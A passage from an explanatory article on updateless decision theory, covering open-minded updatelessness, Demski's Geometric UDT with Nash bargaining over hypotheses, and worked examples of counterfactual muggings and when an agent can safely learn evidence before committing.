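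The authors illustrate the costs with a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor that moves first. Alice plans to hold out whatever happens, expecting the predictor to foresee this and yield. This gives her a payoff of 0. If the predictor holds out, she gets −1 by yielding and −10 by crashing. She then sees it hold out, which she had thought impossible, and realizes for the first time that she might be facing a "crazy" predictor that always holds out. The best policy depends on the probability she should have given to that type:

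| Corrected prior for a crazy predictor | Value of holding out | Value of yielding | Open-minded Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.5 | −1 | Holds out |
| 50% | −5 | −1 | Yields |

Alice yields if the corrected probability is above 10%. But a normal predictor can take advantage of this. If it knows that holding out will make her think of crazy predictors and yield, it holds out. She then gets −1 against an opponent that would have yielded to a closed-minded agent. She could prevent this by refusing to revise her policy whenever revising it would let someone exploit her, but her expected payoff in the 50% case would then be −5. Macé, Clifton and Kollin show that no rule can always be both optimal by the corrected prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the optimal rule.

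An open-minded agent might still want to become closed-minded if revising its policy takes a lot of resources, if it expects to acquire beliefs or preferences it doesn't endorse, or if others respond better to an agent whose policy is easy to predict. Soto thinks open-mindedness only helps to find partial commitments that look good by our current prior, and doesn't remove the trade-off between learning and commitment. A commenter replied that if an agent knows a specific reason why staying open-minded would hurt it, the open-minded rule can itself recommend becoming closed-minded. Without such a reason, assuming that staying open-minded is harmful would be arbitrary.

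The proposal leaves logical uncertainty for future work, so it doesn't settle the mugging with a digit. Calculating a digit isn't awareness growth by the proposal's definition, which suggests that an open-minded agent should still pay. The case is less clear if the agent discovers a much faster way of calculating pi, because it has certainly thought of something new. If the prior it "should have had" includes the results of the new method, the agent knows the digit from the start and refuses to pay.

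In his 2024 defence, Demski goes further and questions the prior itself. He imagines people who want an AI to use the human prior but can't tell which of two candidates that is. If the AI mixed the two and never updated on which was right, the result could be disastrous by the standards of the correct prior, so they would want the AI to find out which is correct and use it. Demski thinks we are in the same position, because we are still working out which prior we endorse.

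Demski's critic objects that any agent that updates has a reason to replace itself with one that doesn't. Demski answers that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would keep its own rule either, and that one with a broad, ignorant prior would probably rewrite itself for foolish reasons. His reply weakens the case for keeping one's earliest probabilities forever, but it doesn't establish which probabilities an agent should use for a digit of pi.

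*Geometric UDT* (2025), also by Demski, turns these ideas into a definite rule. Its example is an AI whose builders think people value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability. The AI can soon find out which. Satisfying people is worth 100 if they value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies. If only the actual world matters, learning the answer and acting on it is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95, while always making rainbows is worth 50. An updateless AI therefore chooses to learn the answer.

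But suppose that the correct value, whichever it is, gives as much weight to what the AI would do in the other case as to what it actually does. Always making rainbows is then worth ½ × 200 = 100, while learning is still worth 95, so the updateless AI makes rainbows even after finding out that people value puppies.

To prevent this, Demski treats the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. If they can't agree, the AI does what an agent that updates would do. Otherwise it chooses the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback, as in the Nash bargaining solution. The puppy hypothesis would do worse than the fallback if the AI made only rainbows, so it would reject that policy, and the AI makes puppies if people value puppies.

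An agent following this rule would not pay in the digit mugging, where the two hypotheses are "odd" and "even". The fallback gives both hypotheses $0. Paying would give the odd hypothesis $10,000 but cost the even one $100, leaving it worse off than the fallback. Demski had noted this difficulty in 2024 and suggested that an agent might still sometimes pay as part of a larger bargain. Suppose a second predictor uses the same digit but asks for $100 when it is odd and rewards payers when it is even. Paying both predictors gives each hypothesis $9,900, so the rule allows it.

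The rule also can't help when one hypothesis's values are exactly the opposite of another's. No policy can benefit both, so the product of the gains is never above zero, and the rule can't choose between the fallback and policies that benefit all the other hypotheses. A commenter also defended the updateless AI's choice in the second example, arguing that if each value really gives both cases equal weight, rainbows take fewer resources and there is no point in finding out which value is correct. Demski replied that people care about satisfying their true values, whatever those are. LessWrong's topic page on *Open-minded updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, lists no later post than this one.

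### What the agent can safely learn first

*Doubts about Updatelessness* gives an example in which the agent should look at some evidence before it commits. The first of two random bits is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second matches it 75% of the time. A predictor asks the agent for $1 if the second bit is 0, and pays it $2 if that bit is 1, provided the agent would have paid on a 0. The agent may look at the first bit before choosing its policy.

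If the agent commits without looking, paying is worth

0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50

If it looks and sees a 1, paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25, so it commits to paying. If it sees a 0, paying is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25, so it refuses. Looking first is therefore worth

0.5 × $1.25 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.625

This calculation assumes that when the predictor imagines the second bit coming out differently, it leaves the first bit as it really was. Suppose it always imagines the first bit as 0 instead. The values change as follows:

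| Policy | Predictor keeps the real first bit | Predictor always imagines a first bit of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Pay only if the first bit is 1 | +$0.625 | −$0.125 |
| Pay only if the first bit is 0 | −$0.125 | +$0.625 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

In the right-hand column, the best policy is to pay only if the first bit is 0, but the agent must choose it before looking. If it looks first and sees a 0, it no longer counts the rewards it would have received with a first bit of 1, so paying seems to be worth −$0.25 and it refuses. If it sees a 1, it also refuses, because the predictor only considers what it would do after a 0 and paying can't earn it anything. It gets nothing in either case.

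The post generalizes from the left-hand column. Let x be the information the agent can look at, y the fact that the mugging turns on, and π a policy that specifies what to do for each y. If the reward r depends only on π and y, then

E[ max over π of E(r(π, y) | x) ] ≥ max over π of E(r(π, y))

The left side is the value of looking at x before choosing a policy, and the right side is the value of choosing without looking. Looking is always at least as good, because the policy that is best without looking is still available afterward. This is the standard argument that free information can't hurt, applied to whole policies instead of single acts. It fails if the reward also depends on what the agent would have done had x been different. But information that the predictor holds fixed is never harmful, so the agent should learn as much of it as it can before committing.

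This gives a partial answer to Soto's regress. Before a mugging over a digit of pi, the agent can safely learn the rules, the digit's position and how common frauds are, as long as the predictor doesn't change any of these when it imagines a different digit. It can't safely learn the digit itself. In the mugging over a 100-digit number, it can safely learn the number's length but not whether the number is divisible by 3, because a predictor that imagines a multiple of 3 to be prime also has to imagine that it isn't divisible by 3.

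The agent still has to know what the predictor will hold fixed, and predictors can differ. For example, an obscure way of calculating pi is safe only if the predictor's alterations don't affect it. An agent writing a general instruction for predictors it has never heard of can't be sure which facts are safe. The proof also uses ordinary probabilities, so it doesn't quite apply to logical uncertainty, as the post acknowledges.

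If a fact isn't safe, the agent may still be able to use it once and then forget it, as in Soto's television quiz. Forgetting would help the computation-updating agent in particular, because once the digit is no longer among its calculations, it goes back to assigning a 50% probability to the digit being even, and it pays when the predictor announces that it is. But an agent that has just learned that the digit is even would rather remember it and save the $100, so it has to arrange to forget before it does the calculation.
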